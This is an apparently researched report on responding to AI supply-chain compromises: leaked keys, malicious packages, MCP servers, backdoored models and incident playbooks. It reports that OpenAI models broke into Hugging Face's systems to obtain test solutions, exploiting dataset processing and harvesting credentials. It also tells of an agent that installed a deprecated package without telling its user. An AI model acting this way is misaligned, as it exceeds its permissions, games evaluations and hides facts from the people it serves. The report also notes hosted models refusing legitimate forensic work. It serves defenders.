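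On 21 October another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI. News reports blamed a leaked LiteLLM master key, which belonged to LiteLLM itself, not to a customer using its gateway. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the key controlled the company's own copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. The platform is separate from the gateway.

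The key had leaked on 27 May in a configuration file that LiteLLM published by mistake in a public GitHub repository. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the file's history and recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key, which still worked 136 days later. Overwriting the history doesn't remove copies other people have made, and GitHub can keep the old version available to anyone who has its address.

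Jensen and Wang describe how the attacker used it, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds the times, which are in UTC:

1. On 10 October the attacker logged in to the Agent Platform and took the GitHub token that its agents used. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. GitHub did not ask for a second login factor, because the owner had already supplied one when creating the token.
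2. Between 22:11 and 22:12 that evening, the attacker ran scripts in LiteLLM's build system that sent out the tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of these runs minutes later.
3. On the morning of 21 October the attacker tried to redirect the release pipeline to a lookalike repository, `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`. When the change didn't get approval, the attacker used the owner's token to override the protection.
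4. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI by 11:40, and the Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the gateway, followed at 11:46.

The last step would have been harder a week earlier, when releases still needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had just relaxed this rule so that it could publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway, though this would have been easier to spot in the logs.

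A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the version at 13:23, after 1 hour 44 minutes. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that both parts of the malware ran every time Python started. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, the malware also took the provider keys from the gateway's database. Users of the official Docker image had been safe in March because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it, but in October the image itself was malicious, as were the copies under general tags such as `latest`.

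*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the cloud security company Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A company that learned of the attack when PyPI quarantined the package had less than three hours to revoke its keys before this testing began. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

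### Why the improvements after March did not help

After March, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, in which the release pipeline requests a short-lived token for each release. These tokens replaced the permanent publishing key that the attackers had stolen through Trivy. The attacker in October did not need a permanent key, because anyone who controls the pipeline can make it request a valid token.

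The pipeline also signed the malicious version, so LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. Since November, it has signed releases without a stored key. This removes a key that attackers could steal, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker never needed to copy the key.

The improvements would have been more useful if LiteLLM had applied them to everything that could reach the pipeline. An experimental tool for agents held a token that could be used to rewrite the release system, even though such a tool doesn't look like part of one.

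### Revoking is easy to forget

In routine maintenance, people usually issue a new key, move their programs to it and then revoke the old one. This order avoids an interruption, but it also means nothing breaks if someone skips the last step.

Security advice can be ambiguous about whether to disable old keys. In March, LiteLLM told affected users to "rotate all secrets", but people use "rotate" both for issuing a new key and for disabling the old one. A checklist should require someone to try the old key and confirm that the service rejects it. This check would have taken a minute or two for the master key that leaked in May.

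Deleting a provider's key from a gateway's database stops the gateway from using it, but the key still works for anyone who has a copy, so the company has to revoke it with the provider.

Malware that is still on a machine can steal the new keys too. This was particularly likely with the October malware, because running any Python script in the infected installation, even one written to replace the keys, restarted the stealer. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* tells users to delete the malicious files before they reinstall LiteLLM with pip, Python's package installer. Pip is itself a Python program, so running it in the infected installation would also restart the stealer.

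### A safe order of revocation

The October attack worked because each credential led to others. In this sketch, an arrow means that someone who has the first item can obtain or control the second:

```
Agent Platform master key
  → organisation owner's GitHub token
      → two engineers' GitHub tokens → release pipeline
      → keys for other internal systems
      → release pipeline
          → malicious package → keys on users' machines
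```

If LiteLLM had discovered on 11 October that the engineers' tokens had leaked, replacing only those might not have helped. Once the new tokens were back in the build system, the attacker could have used the owner's token to rerun the scripts that had collected the original ones in about a minute. Replacing the owner's token as well would not have been enough, because the attacker could have used the master key to fetch the new one as soon as someone put it into the Agent Platform.

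A new credential is therefore safe only when the attacker no longer has anything that leads to it. Responders should issue new credentials from the top of the sketch downwards, each only after they have revoked everything above it. The order in which they revoke old credentials matters less, because revoking one early doesn't give the attacker anything new. If a thief is already running up a bill with a provider key, the company should revoke that key first, wherever it is in the sketch.

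Sometimes credentials form a loop, in which each one can lead to the others. The build system could reach both engineers' tokens, and each engineer could probably run scripts there, so either token could presumably have led to the other. Replacing the credentials in a loop one at a time doesn't work in any order, so responders have to revoke all of them before issuing any replacement. LiteLLM did roughly this when it removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not touched.

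For a company whose own gateway ran version 1.107.0, the same reasoning gives this order:

1. Disconnect the gateway, so that the malware can't read or send anything new.
2. From a clean machine, revoke the tokens and end the sessions of any exposed account that can read or create other credentials, such as a cloud administrator or the owner of a GitHub organisation.
3. Delete credentials that the attacker may have created, such as extra SSH keys, authorised applications or virtual keys.
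4. Revoke the gateway's master key, virtual keys and database password, and revoke the model keys with each provider.
5. Issue new credentials in the same order, and install them only on a rebuilt gateway.
6. Try the old credentials and confirm that they all fail.

The main drawback is that every application that uses the gateway stops working between the first step and the fifth. Because attackers test stolen credentials within hours, keeping the old provider keys active until the new gateway is ready is not worth the risk for most companies. A hospital or bank with a critical service might reasonably keep one key active if it has a strict spending limit.

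The method also depends on knowing where each credential is stored and what it can read or change. Working this out during an incident is slow, and the people who know what an old experimental tool can reach may have left. A company can prepare by listing this information for each credential. Even a rough list would have shown that the Agent Platform held the owner's token.

### Old lessons and new ones

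Most of this has little to do with AI. Developers have long published keys by accident, given tokens too many permissions and left passwords where build tools could read them. Trivy and Telnyx aren't AI products, yet the same attackers compromised both with the same methods, and Akamai found the same credential stealer in the malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM. A company that had never used a language model would revoke its credentials in the same order. On this evidence, supporters of ordinary incident response are right that replacing credentials doesn't require a new approach.

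AI changes which credentials exist and what thieves do with them. Few other servers hold credentials for paid accounts with as many suppliers as an AI gateway does. Criminals can immediately use a stolen model key to run models at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Jensen and Wang report that the October attacker searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to AI models. An ordinary checklist may cover cloud accounts and SSH keys but omit accounts with model providers, especially if individual teams opened them.

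Agents also create a new demand for powerful credentials. LiteLLM's platform needed a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes, and somebody gave it the owner's. A token from a separate account that could only propose changes in a few repositories would have been enough, and the attacker could not have used it to take over the release pipeline. Security teams have advised limiting the access of automated programs for years, but they now have to apply that advice to tools that a developer may have set up in an afternoon as an experiment.

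## Finding every affected copy and warning other users

Responders have to find every copy of the malicious component on the company's own machines. Even if the company revokes its stolen keys in the right order, a malicious package overlooked on a second laptop can steal the new ones. Other organisations probably have copies too, and somebody has to warn them.

### What an AI bill of materials records

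If a company keeps an AI bill of materials for each of its systems, responders can start by searching those lists. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommended minimum contents for these lists. They fall into seven groups, which cover the list itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

For each model, the list should give the name, producer, version, date of the last update and a cryptographic hash of the weights or other files. It should also record the model's lineage, meaning the models it came from and any known models derived from it. If a company learns that one of its models has a backdoor, it can search for the hash to find exact copies, even renamed ones. Fine-tuning or converting a model changes the hash, so responders have to find those versions through the lineage entries, and they will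 miss any that the list's author didn't record correctly.

The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) thinks it may become a reference point for contracts, procurement and incident response. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says it expects such lists to shorten the response to breaches.

AI systems also contain ordinary software, and in July the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 17 partner agencies updated the separate guidance on listing its components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) asks for a list of every component, including the packages that other packages depend on, and a new list with each version. Whoever writes the list should state which details they don't know or are withholding. Recipients should be able to conclude that a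 newly reported vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't on the list. Responders could rule out a malicious package in the same way, but only if the list matches what is running.

### What the list misses

The G7 guidance has no element specifically for MCP servers, agent skills or instruction files. An author could list an MCP server under the system's components or its external services, and careful authors might choose differently, which makes automatic searches less reliable. CISA lets authors leave out files that contain no code, but also allows them to include configuration files that matter for security. A list could therefore follow the guidance and still omit a poisoned AGENTS.md.

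A repository that a developer copied from GitHub, as the MIOU victims did, may not be on any list either, because no package manager recorded the installation. Git normally saves the address the copy came from, so responders can search for that. If the developer downloaded a zip archive, responders have to compare the files instead.

Remote servers are harder to list because they change without anyone installing anything. CISA notes that hosted software changes so often that making a new list for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the customer, and suggests taking snapshots automatically. That may work with an honest provider, but the operator of a malicious MCP server could supply a false list. A company is therefore better off keeping its own dated copies of the tool descriptions.

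The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered adding a system's level of autonomy but decided against a separate element for it. Such an element would have helped responders judge how much damage a compromise could do. If 50 machines have the same poisoned skill, the first to examine are those where the agent could run commands without a user's approval.

### Pinned servers with changing dependencies

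Even a correct entry for a pinned MCP server can be misleading. In *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026), James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight describes a server in the company's lab that was set to run one fixed release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its settings. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including its encryption library.

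The agent started the server with uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. The settings fixed the server's version but not the versions of the packages it depended on. The project had a lock file, which gives an exact version and hash for each package, but uvx ignored it. Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it selected versions of roughly 60 packages from PyPI again. An inventory that recorded only the server's version would not have shown changes to those packages.

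FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that the malicious LiteLLM release of March reached FutureSearch through the same launcher. That release was available for about two and a half hours. A server that depends on LiteLLM and rebuilds its environment every two days, at a random time, would have about a 5 per cent chance of rebuilding during those hours. A company with 200 machines running such a server would expect about ten to be infected, and probably more if the attack came during working hours. All 200 would have the same entry in the inventory, so the inventory would not show which ones were infected.

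The launcher's cache may show which ten. On Corelight's machine, the cache still held 19 builds of the same release. Responders should copy the cache before anyone clears it, because an infected build may be the only record that the malicious package was there.

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, each installation or each build of a ready-to-run image. These were not random samples, so the share among all MCP servers could be quite different. Lagermann's remark that every administrator he had asked used at least one such server is even weaker evidence.

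The remedy is to install the server once from its lock file, start that copy directly and switch off update checks. Corelight did this with five servers. Agents started them 457 times over the next two weeks, and their packages never changed. But freezing packages this way also blocks security fixes. When Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones uvx would have fetched that day. Frozen servers therefore need regular checks for known vulnerabilities. Lagermann's team checks the servers it maintains every night.

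### Servers that agents install

Coding agents sometimes choose and install MCP servers themselves. The security company Glow Labs examined transcripts of sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a server that its maintainers had abandoned. In 98 per cent of them, the agent seems to have taken the package's name from its training data (Zorz, 2026, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*). In the rest, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow Labs looked only at sessions involving abandoned servers, so the figure doesn't show how often agents choose them.

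In one example, a developer asked for a GitHub server and the agent chose an archived one from Anthropic instead of GitHub's own. Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the archived servers. The worst lets an attacker run any command through a server meant for controlling a browser. The maintainers won't fix it because they archived the project in May 2025.

These servers are insecure, not malicious, so they don't meet the working test for a supply-chain compromise. But a malicious server that an agent installed would be just as hard to find. The agent starts the package through npx, npm's counterpart to uvx, so no project file lists it as a dependency. The company's software inventory doesn't register an application, and endpoint tools show a trusted program installing a public package, which looks routine.

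| What responders are looking for | Why the inventory may miss it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A package underneath an MCP server | It gives only the server's version | The launcher's cache and the packages installed now |
| An MCP server installed by an agent | No project file mentions it | Agent settings, session transcripts and the npx cache |
| A copied repository | No package manager installed it | The address saved by Git, or hashes of the files |
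| A remote MCP server | Its software is on someone else's computer | Agent settings, network logs and saved tool descriptions |
| An instruction file or skill | It may contain no code | Files on each machine and in shared repositories |
| A fine-tuned or converted model | Its hash differs from the original's | Lineage entries and training records |

Searches like these need a name, an address or a hash, but attackers often publish the same malware under several names, so responders also have to search by behaviour. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* suggests looking for changed hashes, dependencies that nobody knowingly installed, calls to unknown domains, unauthorised changes to settings, and agents that suddenly behave differently. Most of these signs also have innocent explanations; for example, changed packages were normal on Corelight's machine.

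### Why deletion is not a recall

Deleting a malicious package such as postmark-mcp from npm prevents new installations but leaves existing copies running. Registries such as npm and PyPI generally have no contact details for the people who installed a public package, because installing one doesn't require an account. Many MCP marketplaces only link to code on GitHub, so they may have no record of downloads.

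npm can display a notice when someone installs a package that its maintainer has marked as deprecated. This does little for people who installed it earlier, and an agent can ignore it. In one of the sessions that Glow Labs examined, the agent looked up a package, received the notice, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user. PyPI published an account of the LiteLLM attack, but affected users still had to come across it.

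In Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, the author claims to have uploaded a dataset of 1,050 code examples in October 2025, 50 of which taught a model to run hidden commands. The author reported it after six months and 2,400 downloads. Hugging Face supposedly removed the dataset within 48 hours and said it had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it.

The story is plausible, but its only source is one author's account, and the picture of the dataset's page is an AI-generated mock-up. The story therefore doesn't establish what Hugging Face can or can't do. The hub does let publishers require users to log in and share contact details before downloading a model. An honest publisher who later found a problem could use those details to warn users, but an attacker wouldn't.

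If the story is true, warning the downloaders would have been only the first step. Some of them may have trained models on the data and passed the models on to people who had never heard of the dataset.

Machine-readable security advisories can reach users whom nobody can identify. The producer publishes a file that names the affected component and versions, and each company's software checks it against the company's bills of materials. CISA describes two formats for this, CSAF and VEX, and expects companies with bills of materials to respond much faster than those without. The software won't find a match if the advisory and the bill of materials identify the component differently, or if the bill lists an MCP server but not the affected package it depends on. The small firms that most need these warnings are the least likely to have the software to receive them.

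Early warnings are often incomplete, as Cursor's and LiteLLM's were. A company that searches only once may miss a correction, so someone should check the original notice again over the following days.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

An attacker who breaks into the hub itself causes a bigger problem, because any model or dataset on it might then be suspect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems through a malicious dataset. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which were trying to get the solutions to an internal test of their hacking abilities.

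Hugging Face later gave a more precise account, which the security company Elastic summarises. Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that people upload, and the agent exploited this in two ways. It first used HDF5, a scientific data format in which one file can refer to data stored in another, to make the server read its own local files and return their contents, including secrets. It then placed code in a template written in Jinja, the language of most chat templates, and the server ran it. From there the agent collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

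For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary intrusion through a malicious dataset, because anyone can upload datasets to the hub and the company had no reason to trust this one. It would have become a supply-chain compromise for the hub's users if the agent had altered a model and they had then downloaded it.

Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also said it had checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. The first statement is weaker because Hugging Face could find no evidence of tampering without comparing every file with a trusted copy. The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, but only those that Hugging Face could recover, partly from the agent's own logs on an outside server. Responders to a criminal attack would seldom have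 such logs.

According to Hugging Face's later account, the only customer content the agent accessed was test solutions in five datasets. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this number covers the customer content Hugging Face identified, not everything the intruder reached. Elastic says the agent also reached source-code management systems. Companies that had recorded the hashes of their downloaded models before July could check for themselves whether the copies on the hub had changed, while others had to rely on Hugging Face's findings.

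Hugging Face cut off the agent's access on 13 July and disclosed the incident three days later. It closed the two routes, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials it knew the agent had reached. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke OpenAI's credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI found that its models had used exposed logins for four accounts on other services, and said it was notifying the services' owners.

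Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It also promised to contact affected parties directly, which is easier with account holders than with anonymous downloaders. Replacing every token is sensible while the extent of a breach is unknown, but it makes work for all users when only a few may need to do it. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether there was a notification feed for future incidents.

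### When hosted models refuse to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the agent's logs, which contained more than 17,000 events, with leading AI models over the internet. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. This also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company.

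Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. Downloading one during the incident would be a bad idea, especially if the hub that supplies it is under investigation. OpenAI has since accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. A company could apply for such access in advance, but it would still be sending attack data to an outside provider.

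This is one reason to prepare separately for AI, though it has little to do with the malicious dataset. Any intrusion with thousands of automated actions would raise the same problem, even at a company that doesn't develop AI.

Detection looks more like ordinary security work. Elastic claims that its existing rules "cover multiple stages of this attack chain". For example, they flag a data-processing program that unexpectedly starts a command line, or a program that collects credentials and contacts an unusual address. The claim is believable, since none of this behaviour is specific to AI. But Elastic sells the product, worked from public reports and does not claim complete coverage. It also doesn't say how many false alarms the rules would have raised on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's own detection relied on a language model to pick out the important signals from the daily noise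 and connect them.

The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day. Reaching a responder quickly probably matters as much as the choice of detection rules.

### Who has a legal duty to report

The European Union has several reporting duties, but they were not designed as a recall system for malicious components. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and applies only once there has been harm. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, while later amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems themselves. Those requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as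 medical devices. The reporting duty is therefore in force before most of the rules it is meant to support.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives more practical detail. Its Commitment 9 concerns serious incidents with models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers of these models report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. Someone who publishes a small fine-tuned model on a hub is very unlikely to be one of these providers.

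The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. CISA notes that it requires manufacturers to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. That documentation is mainly for regulators, so a customer may still have to ask for the bill of materials. The Act also requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are largely exempt, which leaves out many of the people whose packages and models end up in AI systems.

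Data-breach law is the law most likely to affect a company that only installed a malicious component. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation generally has to notify the authorities if someone gains unauthorised access to personal data it is responsible for, and may have to tell the people concerned. Hubs also hold personal data about their users. Hugging Face reported an earlier breach, in 2024, to data protection agencies and the police, according to Gülen (2024), *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*.

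| Duty | Company that installed the component | Publisher | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Only if it provides a high-risk AI system | Only if it provides a high-risk AI system | Not merely for hosting files |
| Code of practice, Commitment 9 | No, unless it also provides one of the most capable models | Only providers of the most capable models | Not merely for hosting files |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if it sells a product that contains the component | Yes, if it supplies the product commercially | Only for software that it supplies itself |
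| GDPR | Yes, if the breach exposed personal data it controls | Yes, if the breach exposed personal data it controls | Yes, for example for data about account holders |

None of these duties seems to require a hub to warn everyone who downloaded someone else's malicious model. The publisher is the attacker, and the hub only hosted the file. A victim who reports a data breach tells the authorities and perhaps its own customers, but not the other victims.

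### What a report should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues base their proposed incident reports on the agent records they want companies to keep. The table shows what the main elements would reveal if a poisoned tool description had made an agent send a password file to an attacker.

| Proposed elements | What they would reveal |
|---|---|
| Messages and the model's reasoning | What the user asked for, and when the agent began following other instructions |
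| Origin of outside data; everything read and written | Which server supplied the description, and whether the agent saved the instruction |
| Autonomy allowed and autonomy exercised | Whether a person could have stopped the agent, and whether anyone approved the action |
| Tools available and tools used, with inputs and responses | Which tool sent the file, and where to |
| Actions on the operating system | Which files the agent opened and which commands it ran |
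| Identity, authentication tokens and chain of delegation | Whose permissions the agent used, and which access to revoke |
| Trust boundaries | Whether the agent was supposed to treat the server as trustworthy |
| Other agents, and the messages between them | Whether the instruction spread |

A full report of this kind could also do damage. Any reader could use working authentication tokens printed in it, so responders should revoke the tokens first or identify them without printing them. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose trade secrets in a mandatory report. They distinguish between the evidence a company keeps and the smaller part it discloses. For published reports, they prefer fixed categories to free text, because details in a narrative can identify the victim.

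One proposed model is aviation. European law provides for both mandatory and voluntary reports of aviation safety problems, has identifying details removed, and protects the people who report. A similar system for software would give companies less reason to hide incidents, though it would have to deal with far more organisations.

The proposed elements explain what happened inside one organisation better than they help another check whether it is affected. The second organisation needs the component's exact name, version, hash and source, the period when the malicious copy was available, and a list of the traces the component leaves behind. It doesn't need the first organisation's messages or its agent's reasoning. A good bill of materials includes the name, version, hash and source, so a company that keeps one could send out a useful warning within hours, long before finishing the full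 report.

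## What a dedicated response procedure would contain

A company that finds every copy of a malicious component can still make the breach worse by acting in the wrong order. For example, if it wipes a laptop before copying an AI agent's records, it may never learn what the agent sent out. The right order is mostly that of ordinary incident response, but models, MCP servers and development environments add a task or two to nearly every step.

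### The steps in order

A company with a good general plan already has roughly what the second column of the table contains.

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Add for a model | Add for an MCP server | Add for a development environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Contacts, backups, authority to isolate machines | Approved hashes, lineage records, a replacement model | Saved tool descriptions, a way to block one server for everyone | Approved copies of settings and instruction files |
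| Signals | Malware alerts, odd logins, outside warnings | Answers that change after a certain phrase | Changed tool descriptions, tool calls nobody asked for | New hooks, model requests to a strange address |
| Classification | Severity, affected systems | Code at loading, text in the template or behaviour in the weights | Code at launch or text in a description; local or remote | What started the code, and whether an agent followed planted text |
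| Evidence | Memory, disks, network and process logs | Weights, template, configuration, request logs | Server folder, launcher cache, tool descriptions | Transcripts, settings, hooks, agent memory |
| Containment | Disconnect machines, block addresses | Withdraw every copy, stop further fine-tuning | Block the launch command on every machine | Keep agents from starting, pause the syncing of settings |
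| Revocation | Passwords, SSH keys, cloud keys | Whatever the model's tools could reach | Access that users gave the server | AI gateway keys, sessions with AI providers |
| Removal | Malware and its startup entries | Descendants and converted copies | The entry in each agent's settings | Hooks, instruction files and memories, including shared copies |
| Rebuilding | Clean system images and backups | New base model, repeated fine-tuning | Installation from a reviewed lock file | Settings from approved copies, not from the latest backup |
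| Checks | Malware scan, working services | Tests for triggers and quality | Repeated launches with network recording | Restarts and restored settings, with fake keys in place |
| Notification | Customers, authorities | Users of the descendants | The registry or code host, other users of the server | Everyone who shares the repository |
| Review | Timeline, causes, new controls | The model's outputs since it arrived | How the server got approval | Which permissions increased the damage |

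Preparation limits what the later steps can achieve, because tool calls can't be logged after the fact. If full prompts are too sensitive to keep, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, suggests redacting them or storing a hash with the time, user and model. A hash is much weaker evidence, because investigators can use it to confirm a prompt they already have word for word but can't search it for a planted sentence.

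To classify the incident, responders must determine what kind of component is involved and whether it acts through code, text or weights. If it runs code, they isolate the machine. If the only problem is a poisoned description, they stop the agent and review what the agent did. If they can't tell, they should assume the component runs code, because code can do damage fastest.

Published advice conflicts on whether to save evidence before containing the breach. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, by Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, starts with revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing connections and switching off synchronisation. These measures work even before anyone has found the malicious component.

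Matsuoka's order is better against a stealer, because copying a laptop's disk before disconnecting it from the network gives the malware more time to steal data. A laptop that is disconnected but still running keeps nearly all its evidence. A remote MCP server is an exception, since responders have to save its tool descriptions before they disconnect.

### An invented case: nine laptops

The firm in this example and all its figures are invented. It has 120 developers, whose coding agents reach their models through an AI gateway. At 10:00 one morning, a security company publishes a warning about an MCP server on GitHub that starts a password stealer when it launches, much as the MIOU servers did. The firm's central log of new processes shows that nine developers have launched the server, the first 18 hours before the warning and the last 50 minutes before it.

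| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The responder on call reads the warning and notes the server's name, source and hashes |
| 10:05 | A search of the process log finds the nine launches. A search of agent settings finds the server on five more laptops, where it has not run yet |
| 10:10 | The responder cuts the nine laptops off from everything except the security software, leaves them switched on, and blocks the launch command on all 120 |
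| 10:15 | Four colleagues start revoking credentials from clean machines. A fifth starts copying evidence |
| 10:20 | The incident commander, who leads the response, decides which agents to stop |
| 10:40 | Someone checks GitHub, the cloud accounts and the gateway for unusual use of the nine developers' credentials since the first launch |
| 11:00 | The team has revoked 60 credentials and has 20 left |

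The nine laptops held 110 copies of 80 different credentials:

| Credential | Copies | Different credentials |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | 18 | 18 |
| GitHub tokens | 9 | 9 |
| Cloud keys | 18 | 18 |
| AI gateway keys | 9 | 9 |
| Sessions with AI providers | 18 | 18 |
| Database passwords, shared between developers | 36 | 6 |
| Package-publishing tokens | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 110 | 80 |

If each revocation takes three minutes, one person would need four hours to revoke all the credentials, and four people would need one hour. The order follows the rule from the LiteLLM case that the team issues no new credential while the attacker may still hold something that gives access to it. A third of the credentials are gateway keys or sessions with AI providers, which a general checklist may well omit. The count excludes passwords saved in browsers, which the nine developers have to change themselves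 from a clean device.

The database passwords are the most awkward to revoke, because revoking one stops every application that uses it. They can wait until last if the databases accept connections only from the firm's own servers. If anyone on the internet can connect, they should be among the first revoked, even if an application goes down.

Revoking everything by 11:15 may be quick enough for the latest launch, but probably not for the earliest. The attacker in the October LiteLLM breach was testing stolen keys within about four and a half hours. The firm has to assume that someone has already used some of its keys, so the log check at 10:40 matters as much as the revocation.

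### Evidence lost by wiping first

Wiping the nine laptops at 10:10 would remove the stealer, but it would also destroy records that exist nowhere else. *FALC* (2026), which maps where AI systems leave evidence, notes that traces may be on the user's device, a server or both, and that model providers typically keep usage and billing records.

| Evidence | Survives a wipe? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
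| Central process log | Yes | Which laptops launched the server, and when |
| AI gateway log | Yes | Which requests the agents sent to models |
| Provider's usage records | Yes | Whether someone else used a stolen key |
| Agent transcripts and settings | No | Which tools the agent called, with what data |
| Server folder and launcher cache | No | The exact code and packages that ran |
| Contents of memory | No | Malware that never wrote itself to disk |

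The transcripts can be very detailed. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed the personal assistant OpenClaw on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. They found that OpenClaw keeps conversations, tool calls and their results in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, along with older versions of its settings. A deleted conversation usually stays on the disk under a new name.

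However, OpenClaw keeps its running logs in a different folder and deletes those older than 24 hours, typically when it starts up. A responder who restarts the agent to observe it may therefore delete the record of its earlier actions. Tool calls that appear in those logs but not in the transcript can indicate tampering.

Even a complete copy has gaps. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not keep the full tool descriptions or the exact text the model received. Investigators need a malicious server's own files to learn what it sent the agent, which is a good reason to save that server's folder. The study covered one version of one product, so other agents may keep more or less.

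Saving all this doesn't take long. At 200 megabytes a second, copying 32 gigabytes of memory takes under three minutes, and copying a 500-gigabyte disk takes about 42 minutes. The nine developers wait a little longer for clean laptops, but the copying delays nothing else because other people are already revoking the keys.

### Stopping the agents or letting them run

The firm mainly needs to prevent its agents from launching the server again. Stopping every agent would not stop the stealer, which runs without the model. The process log covers all 120 laptops, so the firm knows about every launch. But 12 laptops are switched off, and nobody can read their agents' settings until they reconnect. An agent on any of them could have the server registered and launch it the next morning.

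The sensible decision is to stop the agents on 26 laptops: the nine that launched the server, the five that have it in their settings and the 12 that nobody can check. The other 94 developers can keep using their agents, but nobody may add an MCP server until the search is over. If an agent saves a developer an hour a day, the firm loses 26 hours a day this way, compared with 120 if it stops them all. Stopping the other 94 developers' agents too would protect only against a mistake in the search.

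In two cases, the commander should stop all the agents until a search has cleared them. The first is when the firm has no central process log and so doesn't know who launched the server. The second is when the attack works through text that many agents may have read, such as an instruction file in a shared repository.

A gateway for MCP traffic would make partial stops easier. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a gateway that checks every request against the company's rules, so that an administrator can block one server for all agents at once. The gateway would stop tool calls to a malicious local server, but not code that the server runs when it starts.

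### Who may order a shutdown

In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample role table, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, legal staff advise, and communications staff are informed. This division is reasonable for a customer-facing service that may be down for days, but disconnecting a laptop should not wait for legal advice.

It makes more sense to tie authority to how easily an action can be reversed. The responder on call could disconnect any laptop, block any MCP server or pause any agent for an hour without asking. The commander could extend a pause or stop all the agents. Before acting on a service that customers use, the commander would try to reach its owner for 15 minutes, then decide alone. The plan should name deputies for nights and weekends, when attackers may well strike.

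Responders have to be able to stop an agent on short notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, recommend being able to revoke an agent's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, freeze its task queue and shut down its sandbox, and they advise regular drills. Shutting down a sandbox can destroy evidence, so responders should take a snapshot first. Drills reveal whether the shutdown procedure depends on an account that responders have just revoked.

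### If the component is a model with descendants

Suppose instead that the invented firm downloaded a model 90 days ago and now learns that its weights contain a backdoor. The firm has fine-tuned the model into four others and converted two of those for use on laptops. Seven sets of files may therefore have the backdoor, but a search for the original's hash finds only one of them.

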